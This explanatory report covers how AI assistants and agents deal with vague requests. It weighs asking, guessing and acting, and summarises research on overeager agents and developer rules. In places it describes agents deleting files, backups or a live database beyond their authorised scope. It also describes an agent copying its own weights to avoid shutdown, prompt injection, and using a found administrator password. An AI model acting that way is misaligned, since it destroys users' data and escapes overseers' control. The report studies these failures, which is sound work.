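# How Language Models Handle Vague Requests and Unstated Needs

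## What a request leaves unsaid and how an assistant can respond

Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People make requests to them in ordinary language and rarely state everything they want. An assistant can infer some of the missing detail from context, but only the user knows the rest, so the assistant has to ask, guess, or add what it thinks the user meant. This choice matters more now than when assistants only answered questions, because many now work as agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as edit files or send email.

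Suppose a user tells an agent to "tidy the project folder before Friday's meeting." The folder holds four versions of a slide deck, a budget spreadsheet, some notes, a few temporary files and an old data export with an uninformative name. The agent can read, rename, move and delete files, and send email from the user's account. The user has not said which files count as clutter or whether the agent may delete any. The user also has not said who will attend the meeting or whether anyone will open the folder.

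Users normally leave details out of their requests, and this is mostly sensible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of image generation, where a prompt that specified every object, shadow and texture would be nearly as large as the picture. Omissions cause problems when the missing detail matters, which depends on the purpose. In a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table is trivial unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Users may also be unable to say more. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who ask for research may not yet know what they need, or may lack the technical terms for it.

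### Ambiguity, missing information and unstated needs

A request is ambiguous if a reader can reasonably take it in more than one way. If a user asks an assistant to tidy some files before Friday's meeting, "tidy" may mean sorting them into subfolders or clearing out the ones nobody needs. The meeting may be only a deadline, or it may be the reason for tidying. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) counts a question as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers. In one of its examples, a user asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings need different database queries.

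An underspecified request leaves out information needed to do the task the way the user wants. Even an agent that knows "tidy" means clearing out does not know which slide deck is current. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups such gaps under goal, constraint, input and context. For the folder, the goal is what a tidy result looks like, and one constraint is whether the agent may delete files. The input is which folder the user means, if several on the shared drive fit the description. The context includes who is coming on Friday.

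Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, define underspecification mathematically. A problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target variable to determine. If the target has the same value in every complete assignment that fits the rules and the known values, the answer is determined. If the target could have more than one value, the problem is underspecified. Its degree, *k*, is the smallest number of variables that, once known, would settle the target whatever their values turned out to be.

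Their example is a guessing game about an animal that can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (gills, eggs, feathers), so *k* = 3. But if the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough to identify it. Similarly, if the folder's owner answers "delete nothing", the agent no longer needs to know which drafts are disposable. The formalism assumes a single correct target, whereas many arrangements of a folder could satisfy its owner.

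The line between ambiguity and missing information is not sharp. Pu and colleagues list "Send the report to the team" as a case of missing context, but one could equally call it ambiguous if the company has two teams. A workable test is to call a request ambiguous if the agent can list its possible readings. The wording tends to reveal those readings, but it may give no sign that information is missing. For example, a user who wants all customers aged 18 to 34 but forgets to include the ages has made a complete request for all customers.

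An unstated need is something the user wants but has not asked for, and an assistant may be able to infer it from context. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder, having mentioned an hour earlier that a client will browse it on Friday. If the folder's budget spreadsheet lists staff salaries, the user would surely want it kept out of the client's sight, but asking what "tidy" means would not raise the issue. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) describe such a need as "implied, but not stated" by the conversation. In their example, a user has finished planning an event installation and mentions loading the car the next day. One reply wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing in reverse order of installation so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. Harfi and colleagues do not count an assistant as meeting an unstated need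 if it only does the stated task well, asks for clarification, or ends with a stock offer of more help.

### Ways to respond

The agent with the folder has six basic options, and it can combine them.

| Response | What the agent does with the folder | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | Asks whether it may delete old slide decks or should only move them | Before any change |
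| Make a stated assumption | Moves the old decks to an "Archive" subfolder and reports that it took "tidy" to exclude deletion | While it works, or in its report |
| Make a silent assumption | Deletes three decks and reports that the folder is tidy | When somebody misses a deck |
| Answer several readings | Draws up one plan for sorting and one for clearing out | Before any change |
| Offer an extra | Tidies, then asks whether to move the salary sheet before the client sees it | Before the extra happens |
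| Carry out an extra | Tidies, moves the salary sheet and emails the attendees a link to the folder | Afterwards, if at all |

An assistant can ask a clarifying question before or during the work, though answering it takes some of the user's attention. It can also make an assumption, and either state it or not. The result may be the same either way, but a user who is told about the assumption in time can correct it. Leaving an assumption unstated is sometimes fine, since few people want a note about every temporary file.

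Saparina and Lapata propose responding to an ambiguous question by pairing each reading with its own answer. In one example, a passage names a succession of states that held power in Silesia, and after a question about Bohemia the user asks "What other state ruled it?" An assistant could ask which century the user means, or run all the states together in one long answer. The proposed format instead gives Greater Moravia if the user means the state before Bohemia, the early Polish state if the user means the one after, and the Holy Roman Empire if the user means the fourteenth century. They expect at most five pairs and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when the list would be longer. An agent can use this format for plans but not for every action, because some actions rule each other out, such as keeping a file and deleting it.

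The last two rows of the table are unrequested help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) takes the distinction between offering and providing help from research on colleagues. An assistant that *offers* help suggests it and waits for acceptance, while one that *provides* help delivers it automatically. Unrequested help adds to the task, whereas an assumption fills a gap inside it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, moving the salary sheet could count as part of tidying if the request is read broadly.

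### Agents, harnesses and the cost of a wrong guess

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer surrounds it with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and permission checks. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four necessary parts:

- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result;
- an interface to tools;
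- management of the text the model receives at each step;
- controls that do not depend on the model's obedience.

In the folder example, the harness executes the delete command, and it can also hold the command until the user approves. Researchers also use "harness" for software that runs a system through a set of tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this an evaluation harness. The guide also notes that a test of an agent tests the model together with the harness that carries out its commands. The same model could leave the user with different folders depending on whether its harness pauses before deletions.

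When a model only answers questions, the user can read and reject a wrong guess before it has any effect, though it can still do harm if the user relies on it. An agent that guesses wrong may change something before anyone checks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

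Mistakes also build on each other. Suppose the agent wrongly takes the third slide deck to be the current one. It deletes the others, puts a link to the third deck in the agenda and emails the agenda to everyone attending. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the error has now reached people who never dealt with the agent. Pu and colleagues warn of such cascades when an agent silently assumes a missing detail. The risk depends on the action. A user can undo a renaming in seconds, and deletion does little harm if the system keeps old versions.

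### Overreach, error, disobedience and divergent goals

The authorised scope of a task is the set of actions the user has permitted, expressly or by fair implication. Overreach is action beyond that scope in pursuit of the user's own goal. Much of the research calls it overeager behaviour. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, illustrate it with a request much like the one about the folder. A user asks for a clean-up of a directory with two junk files, two project files and a backup that holds the only copy of a live service's passwords and keys. Deleting the junk is within scope. Deleting the backup is not, although it makes the directory tidier. Their definition, slightly simplified, is:

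Overeager(*op*) ≡ *op* ∉ *A* ∧ (*op* changes the environment ∨ *op* reads from a sensitive location)

Here *op* is an operation and *A* is the set of actions the prompt authorises "explicitly or implicitly". An agent overreaches if it looks through stored passwords without authorisation, even if it alters nothing, but not if it considers a deletion and refrains. Whether an agent has overreached therefore depends almost entirely on *A*. The researchers can fix *A* in advance for each test scenario, but with a real user it depends on habits and expectations that may be unwritten.

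Overreach differs from a plain error about the facts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article on the company's coding agent, separates overeager behaviour from "honest mistakes", such as taking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. In the folder example, an agent that deletes a deck because it wrongly believes an identical copy exists elsewhere has made an error, while one that knows the deck is unique and deletes it because it looks old has overreached. Poor work isn't necessarily overreach either. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) defines alignment so that an inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned with the user's request if it is a genuine attempt to advance it.

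Developers classify misread instructions differently. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks for a clean desktop. OpenAI classes this misunderstanding as "misaligned goals", separate from "execution errors". Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) and tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local ones. It attributes a deletion of this kind to a misinterpreted instruction but still classes it as overeager. An agent that misreads its instructions is wrong about both a fact and what it is permitted to do, so some cases are both misunderstandings and overeager actions.

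Disobedience requires an explicit instruction. If the user had added "delete nothing", any deletion would break a rule, even one that tidied the folder. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) therefore look at how agents behave both without a written prohibition, when they have to infer the boundary, and with one, when they only have to comply. An agent can also disobey without overreaching, for example by putting dates at the end of file names when the user asked for them at the front. The taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates unauthorised expansion of a task from failure to follow the expected procedure.

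In all these cases the agent is still working for the user. Lim and Neo reserve "scheming" and "sabotage" for models that pursue goals different from the user's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking agent that copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server to avoid being shut down. Such a goal can also come from a third party who hides instructions in a file the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection.

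In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), an agent assigned to free disk space deletes a company's live database. If it is still trying to free space, the fault lies in one grossly excessive action. If it has abandoned that task and is now trying to destroy data, its objective has changed. A log of commands would look the same in both cases, so claims about an agent's goal need other evidence, such as its written reasoning or its behaviour across many situations.

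### Simulated users and model judges

A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in a test. In the design by Pu and colleagues, the simulated user has the full task description and a record of what the researchers removed from it. It answers questions about the removed details and tells the agent to use its best judgement on anything else. In the folder example, it might be told that the auditors need every draft, and reveal this only when asked. Simulated users make large tests affordable and repeatable but less realistic, because a real user might volunteer the fact, lose patience or not know the answer. Pranav M R and colleagues reproduce some of this behaviour by letting some of their simulated users stop answering.

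A model judge is a language model that scores another model's behaviour. It is useful when no simple check exists, such as for deciding whether "tidy" fairly implied deleting the old export. Harfi and colleagues fix the scoring criteria before the assistant replies and require the judge to support each score with a quotation from the reply. A judge's scores can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating judges against human graders. Ordinary code can check facts, such as whether a file still exists after an agent reports success.

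Evidence on how assistants choose among these responses comes from several kinds of source. Theory covers when a clarifying question is worth asking, and developers' published rules show what companies intend. Controlled tests isolate a single behaviour, usually in artificial conditions. Logs of real use show what happens, but not always what the user wanted. User studies and surveys record how people react. Incident reports document actual harm but cannot show how common it is.

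## When it pays to ask, guess or act

People can leave much out of a request because listeners are good at filling it in. The standard account of how they do this is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other to contribute what their shared purpose requires. A contribution should be true, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the purpose needs but no more.

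Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks this. Grice calls such an implied meaning a conversational implicature. Requests often work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Paul Grice* describes a listener who infers that a speaker's question is meant as a request.

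Grice extends the account to practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, though it might be welcome later. An assistant can therefore do too much as well as too little, or offer useful help at the wrong time.

These inferences depend on shared knowledge. According to Grice, a hearer relies on the meaning of the words, the expectation of cooperation, the context and other background knowledge, and on the assumption that both parties share all of this and know that they do. That assumption often fails between a user and an assistant. A colleague of five years who is asked to tidy the project folder knows that the auditors come every spring and want to see old drafts. An agent that has only the file names cannot know this, and the user may not think to mention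 what everyone in the office knows. The agent then has to choose what to do without being sure what the user meant.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), an early and influential paper on this choice, sets out twelve principles for software in which either the user or the system can take the initiative. Several deal with uncertainty about what the user wants. Under these, the system should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting on a guess, ask the user about the doubts that matter, and make a poor guess easy to reject.

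Horvitz illustrates the principles with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or drafted an appointment.

The choice between acting and doing nothing depends on the probability *p* that the user wants the service. Let *b* be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user wants it, and *h* the loss from acting when the user does not. The two options have equal expected value at

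*p*\* = *h* / (*h* + *b*),

and the system should act only when *p* is higher than this. Asking adds a third option. It is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than simply doing what the user wants. There are then typically two thresholds: the system does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks in between.

### When a question is worth its cost

Similar reasoning gives a rule for requests that have more than one reading. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's preferred reading is right. Acting on the right reading is worth *V* to the user, acting on a wrong one costs *C*, and a question that settles the matter costs *q* in time and attention. An agent that guesses can expect *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*. An agent that asks always ends up with the right reading, so it gets *V* − *q*. Asking is better when

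*V* − *q* > *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)(*V* + *C*) > *q*.

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the value of the right result plus the damage done.

An agent might be 80% sure how the user wants the folder sorted. If the right arrangement adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 2, the left side is 0.2 × (10 + 2) = 2.4. The agent should ask if a question subtracts 1 point and guess if it subtracts 3. If the agent is instead 80% sure that the user wants the old drafts deleted, and a wrong deletion would subtract 90 points, the left side rises to 0.2 × (10 + 90) = 20 and the agent should ask in both cases.

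| Loss if wrong | Value of guessing | Value of asking at *q* = 1 | Value of asking at *q* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 7 |
| *C* = 90 | −10 | 9 | 7 |

In the deletion case, guessing is also worse than leaving the folder alone, which has a value of 0. If the user is away, the agent should wait or do something it can undo, such as moving the drafts to an archive. Horvitz similarly recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly under uncertainty. When LookOut could not identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

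The example also shows why an agent should not use one fixed confidence threshold to decide when to ask. At *q* = 1, it should ask about sorting the files if it is less than about 92% sure, and about the deletion if it is less than 99% sure. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guessing games in which a correct animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, an agent that estimated the value of each question scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task, the method equalled or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the penalty themselves, and a deployed agent would have to estimate it.

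People seem to follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) model the decision to ask using expected regret, which equals (1 − *p*)(*V* + *C*) in the example above. In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When they did not know the customer's tastes, they tended to ask a clarifying question when the menu was long and list everything when it was short. In the second, 118 people rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to instructions such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but having three possible actions rather than two made little difference. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. Participants only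 imagined these situations, so the experiment may understate how much stakes matter in practice.

So far the calculation has treated a wrong guess as final, but users can often correct one. If a correction costs *r* and restores the full value, guessing has an expected cost of only (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 2 this is 0.4, so a question that costs 1 is not worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for corrections in a method called REVOIR, which uses a language model to simulate how the user might answer a question or correct an action, then asks only if asking has the higher expected value after costs. The researchers tested several methods on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, with and without corrections from a simulated user. Only REVOIR reduced the total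 number of questions and corrections when corrections were available. Correcting a wrong guess stays easy only if the user notices it in time, which is less likely when the model doesn't state its assumption.

### Whether to offer an extra

The same approach works for unrequested help. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the user wants the agent to move the salary sheet out of the client's sight. Moving it brings a benefit of 4 if the user wants this and does harm of 2 if not. Reading and answering an offer costs the user 0.5. The agent's options are then worth:

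- doing it: 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2
- offering it: 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3
- leaving it: 0

Offering is slightly better than doing, and both are much better than staying silent. If the extra is instead an email to everyone attending the meeting, the chance and benefit stay the same, but the harm is 20 if the user did not want it sent. The value of sending it falls to −3.2, while offering to send it is still worth 2.3 because the user can decline.

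These figures also give Horvitz's two thresholds. Offering the extra is better than leaving it undone when the chance that the user wants it is above 12.5%. Doing it without asking is better than offering it only when that chance is above 75% if the harm is 2, or above 97.5% if the harm is 20.

In the milder case, the agent does better to move the sheet without asking if the penalty for making an offer rises above 0.6. Either option may also have a drawback that the calculation omits. Harari and Amir found that people felt more threatened by offered or automatic help than by help they had requested, with no significant difference between offered and automatic help.

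### Readings that a model does not know

To estimate *p*, an agent needs some idea of the alternative readings. *What Is a Clarification?*, an October 2026 proposal by Tang, Tomov and colleagues, argues that ambiguity therefore depends partly on the model. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Only a model that knows both answers has to choose between them.

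A question's world ambiguity is the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity is the number that a particular model can supply. A model should abstain if it can supply no valid answer, give the answer if it can supply one, and ask which reading the user means if it can supply several.

Their method for counting these answers, CircleClar, prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each one, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 animated film". The model then answers the rewritten question repeatedly, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The researchers tested four models on two sets of factual questions and one of database queries. CircleClar recovered the known answers most accurately in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Using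 it also generally led to better choices about whether to answer, ask or abstain than just prompting the model to apply the rule.

The proposal explains why two models may reasonably respond differently to the same question, but it is a weaker guide to what the user needs. A model that has information about only the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film will get a wrong answer with no warning. Under the asking rule, the model has given the missing reading a probability of zero. Even the strongest model that Tang and colleagues tested could supply far fewer answers, on average, than the questions allowed. They also acknowledge that their count excludes readings a model can identify but cannot answer. A model might have information that there are two films but not who was in the older one, and asking which film the user means would still be sensible.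 The count also doesn't reflect how likely each reading is or how serious a mistake would be.

### Choosing a few questions from many

A request often has several gaps, and few users will answer a question about each. Pranav M R and colleagues treat this as a problem of spending a limited number of questions well. They define the value of asking question *a*, given the conversation so far *h*, as

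*V*(*a* | *h*) = E<sub>*o*</sub>[max<sub>*y*</sub> E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*]] − max<sub>*y*</sub> E[*U*(*y*) | *h*].

Here *o* is the user's answer, *y* is the result the assistant produces and *U* is its value to the user. The first term is the highest value the assistant can expect to achieve once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the highest value it can expect to achieve without asking. By this measure, a question has no value, even if the assistant would learn a lot from it, when every answer would lead to the same result.

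To make *U* measurable, the researchers take a complete description of an image, split it into details and hide some of them. A result's value is the share of details it gets right, weighted by importance. In one setting the assistant asks exactly as many questions as there are hidden details. In another it decides when to stop, with a limit of twice that number. It is not told how many details are hidden or what the limit is.

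For the simulated users who can lose patience, the probability of answering at most *b* questions when the limit is *B* is (*b*/*B*)<sup>1.5</sup>. With a limit of four, one user in eight stops after one answer, and only about 35% answer all four.

An assistant whose user may leave at any point has reason to ask the most valuable question first. But some questions are useful mainly because they let the assistant ask a useful follow-up. Learning who will attend Friday's meeting may not change how the agent sorts the folder, but if a client is coming, the agent can ask whether the client should see the budget. REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue questions like the one about who will attend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach.

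The formalism also assumes that the user has a fixed target. When Pranav M R and colleagues tested their assistant with people, participants tried to reproduce a picture they could look at throughout. A user who wants a tidy folder may have no specific result in mind, and may form a preference only after seeing a first attempt.

### Wrong probabilities, wrong answers and changing costs

All of these calculations need a reasonable estimate of *p*, and models often give poor ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the confidence models assigned to each of four mutually exclusive options. The figures for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how confidence was measured, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model did.

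Overconfidence matters most when a mistake would do serious harm. In the earlier deletion example, where a wrong deletion loses 90, suppose the agent estimates a 99.5% chance that it is right when the true figure is 80%. It calculates that a question would add only 0.5 to the expected value, less than the 1 subtracted for asking, so it deletes the drafts without asking. The true expected value of deleting is −10, whereas asking would have given 9.

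A model's confidence is harder to measure when questions are ambiguous. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions with a single correct answer, then made a version of each that accepted any of several answers and another that left out information needed to answer. They scored 16 confidence measures by how well each separated good responses from bad ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on the clear questions but 0.42 when the researchers mixed in the ambiguous ones. Every other measure also scored lower. The newest model in the test was GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

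More reasoning does not necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above low. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to work out a better answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question.

The asking rule also assumes that a question settles the matter, but users may misunderstand it, misremember or not know. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, models a question with a fixed cost and an answer that may be wrong. If the answer is wrong with probability *e*, and the agent always acts on it, the rule becomes

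(1 − *p* − *e*)(*V* + *C*) > *q*.

If the agent's own guess is right with probability *p* = 0.8, asking a question has no value once a fifth of the answers are wrong, because an answer is then no more reliable than the guess.

Even a smaller error rate matters when the action is irreversible. If one answer in ten is wrong, a mistaken deletion loses 90 points and asking loses 1, an agent that always asks and acts on the answer scores −1 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. Deleting only when the answer agrees with the agent's own reading is better, averaging 4.4 if the user and the agent make mistakes independently. *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on how often real users answer wrongly, and the error rate probably varies with the question. Most people can say whether they want to keep a file, but fewer can say which of two database queries they meant.

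The downside of asking a question is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on the person and the moment. Horvitz notes that unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, while failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. Data from several LookOut users showed that they preferred to spend longer on long messages before accepting help, so the program waited longer to offer it. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that people may also worry about seeming incompetent if they ask a superior for clarification. Similarly, a user may think less of an assistant that asks something obvious.

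Tsvilodub and colleagues also see no obvious common scale for wasted time and irreversible damage. Scoring a question as 1 and a lost file as 90 is therefore a judgement about what matters to a particular user. LookOut let users make that judgement, either by entering values for each outcome or by setting the two thresholds directly. A fixed setting still cannot adapt when a user has time for questions in the morning but none by the afternoon.

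## What developers tell their models to do

A model usually has no figures for how likely an interpretation of a request is or how much harm a mistake would do, so developers give their models general rules on when to infer, ask or hold back. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its MAI models.

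These rules show what the companies intend, which may differ from how their models behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and warns that Claude may not always live up to it. When Microsoft published its draft, it was not yet using the draft in training. Developers have also disclosed unintended actions by their models, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists one such report from October 2026.

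OpenAI added its main rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025, and the October 2025 edition contains them in full. It has revised the document at least twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes to the guidance on teenagers, false premises and how clearly a model explains its limits. They mention no change to the rules on autonomy or side effects, although both revisions included small edits that the notes do not list.

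### Working out what the user meant

OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. A user who pastes in an error message without any instruction probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix. In general, a model should assume that users have goals much like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and avoid asking trivial questions. From this default, an agent can infer that the owner of the project folder would like readable file names, but not that auditors need the old drafts, because most folders aren't audited.

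Anthropic distinguishes between a person's immediate wishes, the deeper goals behind them, and the implicit standards a response should meet. In the folder example, the immediate wish is for order and the deeper goal is probably a smooth meeting. One implicit standard might be that links to the files still work afterwards, which the user probably wouldn't mention.

Anthropic warns against reading a request too literally or too liberally. If a user asks an agent to tidy four slide decks for a meeting, lining them up without marking the current one would be too literal, while rewriting the slides to improve the meeting would be too liberal. Knowing that the user wants a good meeting helps the agent interpret "tidy", but the same goal could justify almost any extra work.

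OpenAI says a model may think about a user's long-term goals, but must not pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, an assistant helping a user who is having difficulties with a peer can suggest ways to approach the peer, but must never message the peer on its own initiative. Similarly, an agent that knows about a meeting on Friday can use that to decide which files matter, but not as permission to email the attendees.

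### Stating assumptions and asking questions

If the user's intent is still unclear, OpenAI wants the model to look for an answer that works under several readings of the request, or a guess that would do little harm if wrong. Where it helps, the model should also tell the user what it has assumed or ask a question. Agents should be more cautious and minimise any irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause.

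In the "clean up my desktop" example, an assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. An agent could start sorting the files into subfolders straight away, since that would suit most readings of "clean up". It could ask only about deletion, since deleting all the files would be a disaster under nearly every reading. The same approach works for the project folder.

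In a longer example, a user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the assistant to "book everything" through a saved travel account. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant sends one message before booking anything. It lists the flights, hotel and transfers it plans to arrange, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections.

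OpenAI wants models to ask for confirmation even for some explicit requests. In one example from its Model Spec, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. The assistant violates the spec if it starts without checking first. In the approved reply, it offers to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

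The user's request for deletion is underspecified because the assistant has to decide which newsletters count as unread and which emails count as promotional. Some users will have meant exactly what they wrote and will find a clarifying question unnecessary. OpenAI accepts this drawback because a mistake could be hard to undo.

OpenAI also singles out three situations in which a model should lean towards checking before it does anything costly:

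- the instruction seems at odds with what the user otherwise appears to want;
- the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not";
- the instruction may not really come from the user, for example because it was hidden in pasted text.

If the folder's owner wrote "keep the drafts and delete the final version", the agent should check before it deletes anything.

### Agreeing a scope and limiting side effects

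*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling the effects of what they do. OpenAI limits this by requiring a "scope of autonomy", which is close to this report's "authorised scope". It covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask.

The user and the agent do not have to state the scope each time. In its release notes, OpenAI compares the arrangement to a consultant's agreement with a client and says the agreement can be explicit or implicit. A product can set the scope through its design, such as by offering an option that applies code changes automatically. For a complex task, the assistant can negotiate the scope with the user, as in the London trip example.

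A good scope gives the agent no more access than it needs and settles the most important uncertainties. But OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that the user has to approve trivial actions, because people may get used to approving everything. After approving thirty renames, the folder's owner may approve a deletion without reading it, so too many questions can make an agent less safe as well as more annoying.

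Once the scope is agreed, the agent has to keep to it, even if it believes going further would be in the user's interest. If it cannot finish the task within that scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it should tell the user and ask for approval.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than weighing expected benefits. In the earlier calculation, if a question would have disrupted the user enough, the agent did better by moving the salary sheet without asking. Under the rule, avoiding that disruption doesn't justify moving the sheet if doing so is outside the scope. One argument for the rule is that the calculation depends on the agent's own estimates, and an overconfident agent would too often conclude that overstepping was worthwhile. The disadvantage is that the agent will sometimes interrupt the user to offer something the user would gladly have let it do.

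The rule still requires judgement, because a scope can be implicit. The agent has to judge whether "tidy" already covers moving the sheet, rather than whether the user would benefit from the move.

Even when agents stay within the scope, OpenAI wants them to keep side effects to a minimum and their actions in proportion to the task. It counts spending money and handing work to another agent as side effects. An agent should prefer steps it can easily undo over steps the user would have to undo. For example, it could move old decks to an archive and record where they came from. Before an irreversible step, the agent can make a backup or do a trial run. It can also document what it did and how to repair any damage.

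### Failing a task instead of breaking the rules

Microsoft's draft code puts particular weight on human control. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), written for the consultancy Future Prep, describes three levels of authority. The code comes first, then the policies of operators, who build products with the models, and then users' preferences. A model must fail its task if succeeding would "meaningfully violate" the code.

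This rule follows from the order of authority. If a model could break the code whenever that was the only way to finish a task, a user's request would in effect outrank the code. The code would also stop applying whenever it prevented the model from finishing a task, which is when a limit matters.

Suppose the agent is tidying the folder and finds one of the old slide decks locked, but the meeting notes contain an administrator's password that would open it. Microsoft expects a model with system-level access to use the minimum privileges it needs, and finding a password does not give the agent permission to use it. The agent should leave the deck alone and report that the job is incomplete. As Hennis points out, a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, so support staff should know about the rule before users complain.

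Under OpenAI's rules, the agent would also leave the deck locked at first, but it could then ask for a wider scope. The owner can grant that request if they have the authority to unlock the deck. Users cannot waive either company's highest-level rules in this way.

Both companies also limit how long an agent may keep working. Microsoft requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, and once that condition is met, the model needs new authorisation to continue or restart. OpenAI requires every scope to include a time limit. An agent that tidied the folder on Thursday could not start again on Monday just because new files had appeared.

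Microsoft intends its 37-page draft code of conduct to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In September 2026, Microsoft said it was not using the draft to train its models and that a revised version would follow towards the end of the year. The draft covers only MAI models, not the other models Microsoft uses or hosts. The behavior of a Microsoft product in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether training on the code would work.

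### How customers can raise or lower initiative

Some of the rules developers set for their models are defaults that customers can change. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Context alone can override rules at the lowest level, called guidelines. Only an explicit instruction from a user, or from a business that builds on the model, can override the other defaults.

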